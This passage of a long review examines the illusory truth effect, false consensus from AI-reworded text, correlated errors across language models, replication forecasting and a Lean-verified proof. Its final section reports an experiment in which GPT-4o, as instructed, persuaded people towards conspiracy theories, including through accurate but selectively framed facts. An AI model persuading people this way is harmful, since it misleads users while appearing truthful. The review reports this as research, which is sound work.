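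Shechter and Klauer nevertheless count Experiment 2 in their favour, because the knowledge-conditional model fitted better. Its G² was 13.1 with two constraints, against 47.1 with three for the fluency-conditional model. But 13.1 is itself a poor fit. If the model were correct, a fit at least this poor would arise by chance about once in 700 times. Both models predict that repetition will affect falsehoods more than truths, but among the students it affected truths more (d = 0.50) than falsehoods (d = 0.14, not statistically significant). The fluency-conditional model fitted worse because it predicted a larger difference in the wrong direction.

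Reading a true statement may also make the fact easier to recall later. That would increase the effect of repetition for true statements but not for false ones. Neither model accounts for this, because both hold K constant between new and repeated statements.

### Three experiments that lean the other way

Schmidt and Heck published their own comparison in January 2026, based on three experiments with 618 German-speaking adults, and cautiously favoured the fluency-conditional model. In the first two experiments, they told participants that either 30% or 70% of the statements in the test phase were true, and in the third they said 25% or 75%. They also paid for correct answers in the second and third experiments. In an earlier study, people had judged half of the statements with 89% accuracy and the other half with accuracy little better than chance.

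Averaged over the six groups, repetition raised acceptance of the well-known falsehoods from 21% to 31%, and of the little-known ones from 41% to 51%. The knowledge-conditional model predicts a rise about half as large for the well-known falsehoods as for the little-known ones, while the fluency-conditional model predicts one about a third larger. The actual rises were almost equal, which doesn't fit either model well, but this is only a rough test because the averages combine groups with different instructions.

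The formal analysis was also mixed. Across the three experiments, the fluency-conditional model fitted the pooled answers and scored better on measures that penalise extra parameters. The original knowledge-conditional model did not fit the answers in the second and third experiments. The repaired version, with separate values of K for truths and falsehoods, passed the strict threshold that Schmidt and Heck had set in advance, but it would have failed the usual 5% test in both of those experiments. When they allowed for differences between individuals, the repaired version performed better in the first two experiments and the fluency-conditional model performed better in the third.

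The same experiments raise doubts about what F measures. Under the fluency-conditional model, F for repeated statements in the third experiment was 0.08 among people told that a quarter of the statements were true, and 0.26 among those told that three quarters were. If F measured only how much easy reading sways people, this information should have changed their guesses but not F. Schmidt and Heck therefore do not treat F as a pure measure of fluency. People may be using familiarity as evidence and giving it more weight when they have reason to think that most of what they read is true.

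Neither order is established. Schmidt and Heck suggest that some people may consult their knowledge first while others rely on fluency first, with age as one possible influence. If so, an experiment's average result would depend on who took part.

For people reading in their own field, the uncertainty matters most when they know the relevant fact but don't always recall it. Under the knowledge-conditional model, a researcher who recalls a refutation is protected from the effect of repetition, while one who has momentarily forgotten it is as susceptible as a beginner. The evidence from 2015 no longer shows that this model is wrong, but the evidence from 2025 does not show that making knowledge easier to recall reduces that effect.

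### Whether a truth rating is a belief

Both models explain answers on a truth test. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, object that such answers don't show that beliefs have changed. Beliefs support other beliefs, as when someone who thinks it is sunny outside also thinks it is daytime, and they guide decisions. Someone may rate a claim as truer without using it in either way. If familiarity causes the effect, a person who reads a false claim may keep only a faint memory of it, draw no conclusions from it and make no plans based on it. The memory would matter only if the person met the claim again and had to judge it then. Mikell and Powell point out that the effect would then have much narrower consequences than many psychologists fear.

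The objection has less force in a research community, where people do see the same claims again and have to judge them, for example when they review a paper or choose what to cite. A feeling of familiarity could influence those decisions without producing a lasting belief. *Illusory implications*, a 2025 article by the same two psychologists, cites a study in which people were more inclined to share information they had seen before, which might be such an influence.

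The best reply to the objection comes from Mikell and Powell, who had expected familiarity to explain everything. They wrote 24 pairs of historical statements in which a false premise implied something about a second statement. One premise was that no American astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which falsely implies that the space shuttle Columbia did not disintegrate over Texas in 2003. Another was that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, which falsely implies that it continued during the world wars. Participants read some of the premises and later judged the implied statements, which they had not seen before.

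In all three experiments, ratings moved in the direction that the premises implied, up for statements like the one about the wartime Tour de France and down for statements like the one about the Columbia disaster. Familiarity with the subject might explain the increase, but it shouldn't make a statement less believable. In a study by Unkelbach and Rom, which the 2025 article describes, people also judged statements less true after reading something that contradicted them, even though they responded to those statements faster than to new ones. Ease of reading can't explain why statements that had become easier to process also became less believable.

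The shifts were small. In Experiment 1, Mikell and Powell told some participants that the premises were facts and others that they were items in a true-or-false quiz. On the scale of their statistical model, judgments of the implied statements shifted by 0.53 in the first group and 0.17 in the second. The quiz group had already judged the premises true or false, so they may have wanted their later answers to be consistent. To address this, participants in Experiment 2 rated the premises only for interest, and judged the implied statements before seeing the premises again. The shift was 0.38 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.56), not far below the 0.52 that repetition added to ratings of the premises.

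In Experiment 3, Mikell and Powell reminded participants throughout the exposure phase that the statements could be true or false, and checked that they had understood. The shift fell to 0.14, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.27. It stayed about the same when they excluded everyone who suspected a hidden purpose or guessed it. But when they reduced the answers to "true" and "false", the interval included zero. All three experiments used the same 24 pairs and tested people in a single session, so they don't show how long the inferences last or whether other material would produce them.

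These experiments answer half of the objection by showing that exposure to a claim can affect what people infer, which a mere feeling of familiarity would not do. They don't show whether exposure affects what people do, because they again measured truth ratings. The 2025 article cites a survey in which people who marked a single piece of vaccine misinformation as accurate were nearly twice as likely to be unvaccinated. The survey links ratings to behaviour, but it can't show that the ratings caused the behaviour, and it didn't study repetition.

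The inferences also create a problem for the view that knowledge comes first. In the knowledge-conditional model, a person's knowledge is separate from what they have recently read and can override it. But if people absorb a little of each claim they read and reason from it, even when warned that it may be false, reading can alter the knowledge they later consult. A researcher who checks a new claim against memory would be checking it partly against earlier, unverified claims.

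## The view that false agreement is the larger danger

On a third view, the main danger is in the evidence that reaches readers, more than in how they process it. A language model can reword one report for many papers, summaries and forum posts, and readers may then count their agreement as many separate confirmations. Careful reasoning is only a partial defence, because agreement between independent sources is a good reason to believe a claim, and the readers' mistake is to assume that these sources are independent. Most of the evidence for this view comes from psychologists and economists who study how people learn from one another, and some of it is older than today's language models.

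### What repeated reports are worth

Bayes' theorem shows how large the error can be. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and a report supporting it is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report then doubles the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33%. Five reports from separate investigations double the odds five times, to 32 to 4, or 89%. But if four of the five merely restate the first, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the odds should stay at 2 to 4. A reader who counts all five as separate ends up at 89% when the evidence justifies only 33%.

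Most sources are neither fully independent nor mere copies. A standard formula covers the cases in between:

effective number of sources = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reports and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two of them. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each of n estimates has error variance σ², their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, the same as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates.

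| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 5 texts count as | 50 texts count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, 50 texts are worth about two independent ones, and adding more texts would never raise the total above two. If the errors follow a bell curve, this effective number can replace the number of reports in the earlier example. Fifty texts that would each double the odds on their own then raise a belief from 20% to 49%, while a reader who treated them as independent would be almost certain.

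The correlation is between the sources' errors, not their wording. If ten laboratories run separate experiments and use the same model to write them up, the reports will sound similar but still be independent evidence. Ten posts in very different styles, however, can all come from one guess. An author who checks a claim before repeating it lowers the correlation, so a restatement can deserve some weight.

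### Whether readers discount a shared source

In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people allow for this. In their first experiment, 240 American adults read invented news articles about Japan's economy, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would continue to improve. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read one optimistic article and one pessimistic article. The second group's ratings should match the third group's if readers count experts, and the first group's if they count articles.

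They responded like the first group. For this experiment and three others with the same design, the table shows how far agreement rose above the level in the group that read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Material | Four separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| 2 | Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 points | 11 points |
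| 3 | Same as 1, but readers identified the sources before rating | 14 points | 11 points |
| 5 | News articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

Forgetting does not explain the result, because participants could pick out the experts' names from a list. Most also thought the difference mattered. In Experiment 4, people first compared the two situations in the abstract, and 50% said articles with separate sources would be more believable, while 16% said this of articles with a shared source. Even among those who preferred separate sources, a shared source had much of the same effect, raising agreement by 14 points compared with 20 for separate sources. That gap was not statistically significant, but each group had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

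Some discounting probably did occur. The gap favoured separate sources every time, and in Experiment 3 it became significant once Yousif and colleagues left out the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings. The result held when they repeated the experiment with that analysis planned in advance.

The bear experiment is the important exception. Four students who each saw a bear are obviously better evidence than one student quoted in four newspapers, and participants treated them that way. This result helps to separate false agreement from ordinary repetition. In the first three experiments, people in the shared-source group read the optimistic claim four times instead of once, so the illusory truth effect could account for part of the rise of 11 to 13 points. But readers of the bear articles read their claim just as often, and it gained only 4 points. Repetition alone therefore seems to have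 added little there, and how people judged the articles as evidence probably explains much of the rise in the other experiments.

Those ideas may have been partly reasonable. Four journalists who choose the same economist might know that the economist is unusually good. Experiment 2 replaced the journalists with students, who lacked the expertise to verify anything but could still have picked the most convincing source. Contested claims in a research field are usually more like the economic forecast than the bear, because nobody can settle them by looking.

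Other experiments suggest that people draw broadly sensible conclusions from agreement. In six experiments with 1,197 British participants, Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, found that people judged informants who agreed to be more accurate and more competent, even when participants had no opinion of their own on the question. These inferences were weaker when the informants had a systematic bias. By contrast, Foster, Huthwaite and colleagues (2012) concluded that repeating misinformation made people more susceptible to it and more confident in eyewitnesses, while the number of sources did not.

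### Double-counting when there is a right answer

It is hard to say exactly how much a second article citing the same economist should count, but Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, used a task where the correct weight was known. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each generated a noisy but unbiased estimate. The control group received these four estimates unchanged. The other group received A's estimate and three reports, each averaging A's estimate with that of B, C or D. Participants knew how the reports were calculated. Enke and Zimmermann compare computer A to a press agency that sells the same information to several newspapers, each of which also has its own source.

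In one round, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 recovers B's estimate of 9, and the same step recovers C's and D's. The average of the four original estimates is 7.75, but someone who averages the four visible numbers gets 9.88, because A's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer from 0 for the correct average to 1 for complete double-counting. The median score was 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports and 0.05 in the control group, with 47 people in each. Tripling the pay left the median almost unchanged, at 0.65, and answers did not improve over ten rounds. In a model with two types of participant, 17% were close to the correct answer and 83% were most of the way to complete double-counting.

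Double-counting exaggerates whatever the shared source reports, so it doesn't favour any particular conclusion. In the round described above, the true number was 10, so people who double-counted came closer to it by luck. Over many rounds, their estimates swing too far in both directions. In a research field, false agreement would therefore make opinion depend too heavily on whichever claims spread first, whether or not they were right.

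The mistake seems to come from failing to notice the overlap. Most participants could do the arithmetic, and in a simpler version of the task the median score fell to zero. Directing people's attention to the independent estimates behind the reports also had a large effect. Trading did not eliminate the mistake. When 144 participants traded assets using overlapping reports, their median score was 0.69, and in the market experiments Enke and Zimmermann described in 2013, prices moved too far in the direction that double-counting predicts.

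People can also undervalue overlapping sources. In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui (2019) found that participants gave too much weight to moderately or strongly correlated information but too little to weakly correlated information. A reader who suspects that everyone in a field has read the same summaries could therefore dismiss evidence that is mostly independent.

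### When the shared source becomes obvious

Four articles may be too few for readers to notice a shared source. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) gave participants mock social media posts about genetically modified crops, ten on one side and one on the other. For one group, each of the ten posts cited a different expert, while for the other, all ten cited the same expert, in different words and from different news outlets. Participants rated their confidence after two, five, eight and eleven posts.

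Between the second and fifth posts, confidence rose about equally in both groups, as in the 2019 experiments. It then kept rising in the group with different experts but levelled off in the group with one expert. The pattern was similar whether the posts supported the crops (132 people) or opposed them (146 people). So people can learn to discount a shared source, at least on a question few of them have strong opinions about.

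The repetition was easy to spot, though, because every post named the expert and the expert's university. Connor Desai and colleagues also left out anyone in the shared-source group who picked more than two experts' names in a memory test afterwards. That rule removed people who mistook one source for several, but it can't have changed the result much, since they excluded only 15 people from the two shared-source groups for any reason. Reworded AI text that names no source gives readers much less evidence of repetition.

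When the cues are less obvious, most people go back to ignoring whether agreement is independent. In a 2025 study by Connor Desai and colleagues, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 Americans judged 60 real claims after reading posts from people who disagreed, who agreed independently, or who agreed on the basis of shared sources. Almost everyone moved towards the apparent consensus, but only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent agreement. Consensus persuaded participants more when a claim seemed to have a definite answer, which would include many claims in a technical field.

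### AI paraphrases of one message

None of these experiments used text from a language model. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, came closest to what people with this view worry about. They collected posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 presidential election was stolen and the other that elites were exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic for profit and power. Campaigners had posted identical or nearly identical messages many times. The team had ChatGPT reword these messages, keeping the meaning and length but changing the vocabulary and the order of ideas. On automatic measures, the rewording made the vocabulary 44% more varied and reduced similarity in meaning by only about 7%.

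The experiment divided 1,200 American adults into three groups. One saw copied messages, one saw AI paraphrases and one saw control posts. In the first two groups, seven of the ten posts on a page repeated the campaign's message. Participants then rated the truth of an exact claim from the posts, of the campaign's broader story and of a related claim. They also estimated how many other people accepted the story and how likely they themselves were to share a post. Afterwards they did the same for the other campaign.

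| Outcome | Paraphrases minus control (95% interval) | Copies minus control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim (1 to 6) | 0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) |
| Belief in the broader story (1 to 6) | 0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) | 0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) |
| Belief in a related claim (1 to 6) | 0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.26) |
| Perceived consensus on the story | 1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | 1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) |
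| Willingness to share | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) |

The results are weak evidence for the view, even though paraphrases raised perceived consensus and copies did not do so reliably. The right test compares paraphrases with copies directly. The difference in perceived consensus between them was 0.53, with an interval from −0.96 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with no advantage for paraphrases. The rise over the control group was also small, roughly 0.16 standard deviations, judging by the interval and the size of the groups. Neither kind of repetition reliably raised belief.

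Copies did make people less willing to share a post, while paraphrases had no reliable effect, but here too the direct comparison between the two was not statistically significant. Dash and colleagues also found that paraphrases raised Republicans' belief in the exact claim more than Democrats', and raised perceived consensus more among people who knew less about the topic. The second finding would matter for newcomers to a field. But both come from exploratory analyses in which the team checked every outcome for differences by party and familiarity and reported only the significant ones, a method that will produce some flukes.

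The lack of an effect on belief is weak evidence that paraphrases are harmless. Participants judged only claims related to what they had just read, but the illusory truth effect is clearest when people judge a mix of old and new statements. Many had probably met these campaigns years earlier, and average belief was low, between 2.5 and 2.9 out of 6. They also recognized both kinds of message as attempts to persuade. On a six-point scale of how hard the writers were trying to persuade, they gave the copies 5.14 and the paraphrases 5.20. A researcher who reads a dozen reworded summaries over several months has much less reason for suspicion. Software would not help that reader much, since the five AI-text detectors the team tried on the election posts did little better than chance on average.

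The wider literature also suggests that rewording a claim does not weaken the effect of repetition. Ye and colleagues estimated an effect of g = 0.63 for gist repetition, where the claim is reworded, and 0.36 for exact repetition. The gist estimate rests on only 16 results, compared with 350 for exact repetition, and the difference was not reliable once they controlled for other features of the studies (p = 0.237). If repetition worked only by making the same words easier to read, gist repetition should have a smaller effect. Its apparent strength fits the idea that repetition makes the meaning easier to process, and implies that experiments with exact repetition are a reasonable guide to the effect of reworded AI text.

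Perceived consensus may depend partly on ease of reading, which makes the third view harder to separate from the first. Dash and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jalbert and Pillai, in which merely repeating a statement made people think that more of the public would know or believe it. They also report that Pillai and Fazio found similar increases in perceived consensus when one source repeated the same words and when several sources expressed the idea differently. If repetition by one source is enough to make an idea seem widely shared, AI text can create an impression of agreement without imitating many sources.

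Repetition can also increase trust in the speaker. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments that paired some sources with repeated statements and others with new ones. Participants later gave more credit to new statements from the sources that had repeated themselves. The third experiment, with 180 people, did not find this effect when participants had not first rated the statements for truth. The fourth, with 435, found it with or without those ratings. The effect would allow false agreement to spread from one claim to the next, because readers would also give more credit to the source's new claims. Heavy repetition may instead reduce readers' trust in the speaker, as it did in Koch and Zerback's study.

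### How alike different models' answers are

Asking several language models gives a reader independent opinions only to the extent that the models' errors are uncorrelated. Since 2025, researchers have measured how similar the models' answers are and how often they make the same mistakes.

The best-known study of similarity between models' answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which put open-ended requests to more than 70 models. It converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. For the 25 leading models, the average similarity between pairs of different models ranged from 71% to 82%. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises the score. They compared pairs of answers that expressed different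 ideas in response to the same request, and 20% to 32% of these pairs still passed the original study's 80% threshold. Answers in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so the models' answers do resemble each other, though less than the raw scores suggest. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) avoids this objection by comparing only answers to the same request. Across 18 models, the average distance in meaning was 0.101 between two answers from the same model, 0.176 between answers from different models, and 0.895 between randomly paired answers. Switching models therefore added only about a tenth as much distance as pairing answers at random. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to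 people and to many models. They found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after allowing for the structure of the answers.

Models that all answer correctly will agree, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. Tests with known answers measure the errors directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged 1,000 items, and the average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.391. The formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

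The models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

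The likely causes are common to most models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists overlapping collections of web text, similar designs, the same basic training task of predicting the next piece of text, and overlapping fine-tuning methods. These causes are unlikely to disappear soon, because developers have good commercial reasons to use the largest collections of text and the methods that work best.

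None of these numbers measures the correlation between AI-written texts in a research field. Part of the 0.391 arises because some items are harder than others, which would also make human judges' errors correlate. Researchers who trained in the same few laboratories and read the same papers also share mistakes, so the models' correlation should be compared with theirs. Authors also give models different data and arguments, which lowers the correlation, while using one model for many texts raises it. Still, the measurements suggest that when several models agree on a disputed point without having been given separate evidence, their agreement should count as two or three opinions at most.

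### Authority built from citations

Research fields produced false agreement long before language models. In 2009, Greenberg analysed biomedical papers that cited one another on a particular claim, and showed that the citations had built up the claim's authority without new data. Each new paper added to n in the formula, but the effective number of sources hardly changed because the papers relied on the same evidence. *Micropublications*, a proposal for recording the evidence behind scientific claims, describes such distortion as common in biomedicine and largely unaddressed. Yousif and colleagues cite a similar pattern outside science, found in an analysis of blogs that deny climate change. More than 80% of the blogs relied on a single writer about polar bears who had done no relevant research.

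Citations can also hide the dependence between papers. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes authors who learn about an original paper from a later one but cite only the original. Readers will assume that these authors consulted the original. If the later paper misreported the original, the same error appears in several papers whose writers seem to have consulted it separately.

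A researcher who takes a summary and its references from a language model does much the same thing, with the model as the uncredited intermediary. As a remedy, *Micropublications* proposes linking every claim to the data and methods that support it, so that anyone can follow the chain back and count the experiments. Greenberg could trace his claim because authors had left citations to follow. When a model supplies a claim from its training data and the author adds no reference, even a suspicious reader can't tell whether ten papers that make the claim have ten sources or one.

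## The view that research fields correct themselves

A field can test whether a much-repeated claim is true without tracing where it came from. On a fourth view, such tests keep a field's beliefs close to the evidence, however much is written. This can work even if repetition sways individual readers, as long as people run tests and publish the results, and those results affect the field's beliefs more than repetition does.

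The view can allow for many published errors, since most do little harm if nobody builds on them. *A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* argues that the important step comes after publication, when a finding becomes part of a field's received wisdom, as the mistaken idea that stress causes ulcers did. The important questions are therefore how often fields accept false claims and how long they take to drop them.

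### Forecasts of which findings will hold up

The best evidence that researchers discount what they read comes from studies that asked them to predict whether published findings would hold up in replications, which repeat a study with new participants. Nearly all the original findings were reported as statistically significant. If researchers believed findings just because they were published, they would have expected almost every replication to succeed.

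Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals. Before the results came in, other researchers traded contracts that paid one token if a finding replicated and nothing if it failed. The final price of a contract serves as the group's estimate of the chance that the finding would replicate. Thirteen of the 21 findings replicated. If a price above 0.5 counts as a prediction of success and a price below 0.5 as a prediction of failure, the group was right about 18 of the 21. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the failures, because the replications had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half the size of the original.

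*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these forecasts with those from three similar projects. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports further markets on classic findings about social psychology and decision making. Half of these findings had more than 1,000 citations, so they are a fair sample of claims that a field has repeated very often.

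| Findings | Number | Replicated | Average market forecast | Market correct | Survey correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2008 papers) | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| All four projects | 103 | 49% | 63% | 73% | 66% |
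| Classic findings | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% |

The forecasters did not take publication as proof. On average, they gave findings in the four projects a 63% chance of replicating, and they could tell stronger findings from weaker ones. But their average forecast was 14 percentage points too high. In economics, the market did no better than someone who predicted success every time.

Heavy citation does not seem to have made the forecasters more trusting. They overestimated the classics by 13 points, about the same as for the other findings. But with only 28 replications, the study could not reliably detect an overestimate smaller than about 25 points. The market correctly predicted the outcome for 18 of the classics, two more than it would have by predicting success for all of them.

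It is uncertain how much of the forecasters' skill came from knowing the field. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that in the pooled data, 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) At those rates, someone who knew only which group each finding was in, and predicted success only for the first group, would have been right about 73% of the time, as often as the markets. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate were right 59% of the time about 27 findings, and 67% of the time when told how strong the original evidence was. Much of the experts' advantage may therefore come from looking at the strength of the evidence, as the fourth view says researchers do.

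The newest and largest project is SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, collected forecasts for 3,000 papers and checked the forecasts for 37 of them against replications. Markets were right 73% of the time and structured group discussions 68%. With so few replications, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the result agrees with the earlier ones without making them much more precise. Software did worse, and none of the programme's three automated methods was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

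The conditions in the four pooled projects and the study of classic findings favoured careful judgment. Forecasters could consult the original papers and the replication plans, the markets paid them for being right, and they were asked directly whether a finding would replicate. In the experiment by Brashier and colleagues, asking participants to rate truth at first reading also removed the effect of repetition on known falsehoods. A researcher who reads a finding in a paper's introduction or an AI summary is not asked whether it is true. The forecasts show that researchers can discount a published claim when they stop to consider it, but not how often they do so in ordinary reading.

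### A proof that anyone can check

When a test is easy to run and decisive, prior beliefs hardly matter. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models produced the proof. It runs to about 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read.

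The lines are in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. One day after the release, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. They used four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from the week before.

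- Does the Lean statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- Does the code prove that statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared them and found an exact match.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several checkers by other programmers, in different programming languages, accepted it. A fault in one program would therefore not have been enough to let a false proof through.

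Repeating the last check takes very little time. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker went through the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. The page provides the files and the commands, so a sceptic whose computer has enough memory can run the check without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland. Processing fluency and perceived consensus can't affect the result, because the checker gives the same answer however many posts have called the proof correct.

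They can still affect what people think a check has covered. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena estimates that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who hears several times that the papers "come with Lean code" could easily believe that a computer has checked every main result. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. According to Aaronson, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction by the time of the Riemann proof.

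A proof can also be valid before anyone understands it. Two days after the release, KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported that nobody yet understood this one, and Aaronson expects that to take mathematicians years. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, which this one has not. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and gives no reason to doubt the theorem. But the checker doesn't settle which ideas in the proof matter or what else those ideas could solve. Mathematicians will form their views on those questions by reading what others write about the proof, and repetition could influence those views as it does in any other field.

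### Fields where a test takes years

Social science is very different. SCORE took seven years and involved 865 researchers, who attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. By the time the results appeared in April 2026, all of those findings had been in circulation for more than seven years. About half of the papers replicated, and the average effect was less than half its original size. Rerunning the original analysis is a simpler check, but the Center for Open Science reports that the original data were available for only 24% of 600 papers, so nobody could do this for most of the others.

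Such tests are also less decisive than a proof checker. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, scored their replications in thirteen reasonable ways, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75% depending on the method. Someone who wants to keep believing a claim after a failed replication can often find grounds to do so.

In the earlier example of false agreement, a reader who weighed the evidence correctly would give the claim a 33% chance of being true, but one who mistook four restatements for separate confirmations would give it 89%. Suppose both readers then learn that the claim has failed a test. If the test was a replication that detects 90% of true effects and wrongly supports 5% of false ones, the failure divides the odds that the claim is true by 9.5. If it was a check that errs once in 1,000 cases, the failure divides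 them by about 1,000.

| What the readers learn | Belief of the reader at 33% | Belief of the reader at 89% |
|---|---|---|
| One failed replication | 5% | 46% |
| Three failed replications | 0.06% | 0.9% |
| One failed check that errs once in 1,000 cases | 0.05% | 0.8% |

After the near-certain check, both readers reject the claim, and the earlier mistake no longer matters. After one failed replication, the misled reader still thinks the claim is almost as likely to be true as false. Two more failures would correct that belief. A slow field can therefore correct itself too, if someone pays for three replications and the misled reader hears about all of them. Until then, people keep choosing problems and citing results based on the mistaken belief.

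### AI conversations that correct and mislead

Language models might shorten that wait, because they can show each reader the evidence and answer objections. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. This result was encouraging for the fourth view because it suggested that AI text could help people revise their beliefs to fit the evidence, even on subjects where they are thought to be stubborn. The study left open whether the model succeeded because the facts supported its case or because it was good at arguing.

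*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated the theory again. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for the theory with some participants and against it with others.

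| Version of GPT-4o | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

When it was not told to be accurate, the model moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than those against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favour.

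Instructing the model to be accurate gave the truth an advantage, partly because the model stopped arguing for the theory in about 15% of conversations. In some of these, it began by arguing for the theory and ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. But the model could still persuade people with accurate claims by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which a reader checking each sentence for errors would miss. Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations in the third experiment, arguing for the theory raised belief by 8.2 points.

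Corrections worked well. In the first experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. However, the correction came within minutes and addressed the specific claims each person had just read. A researcher misled by a summary is unlikely to receive such a quick and specific correction.

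The participants were members of the public, undecided about a theory they had picked, and the team measured their beliefs straight after the conversations, so the size of the changes may not carry over to a research field. The symmetry is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the model's instructions. Researchers often ask a model to help argue for their own hypothesis, which is closer to the instruction to argue for a theory than to the instruction to be accurate. AI text will help a field correct itself to the extent that people use models to test claims as well as to argue for them.

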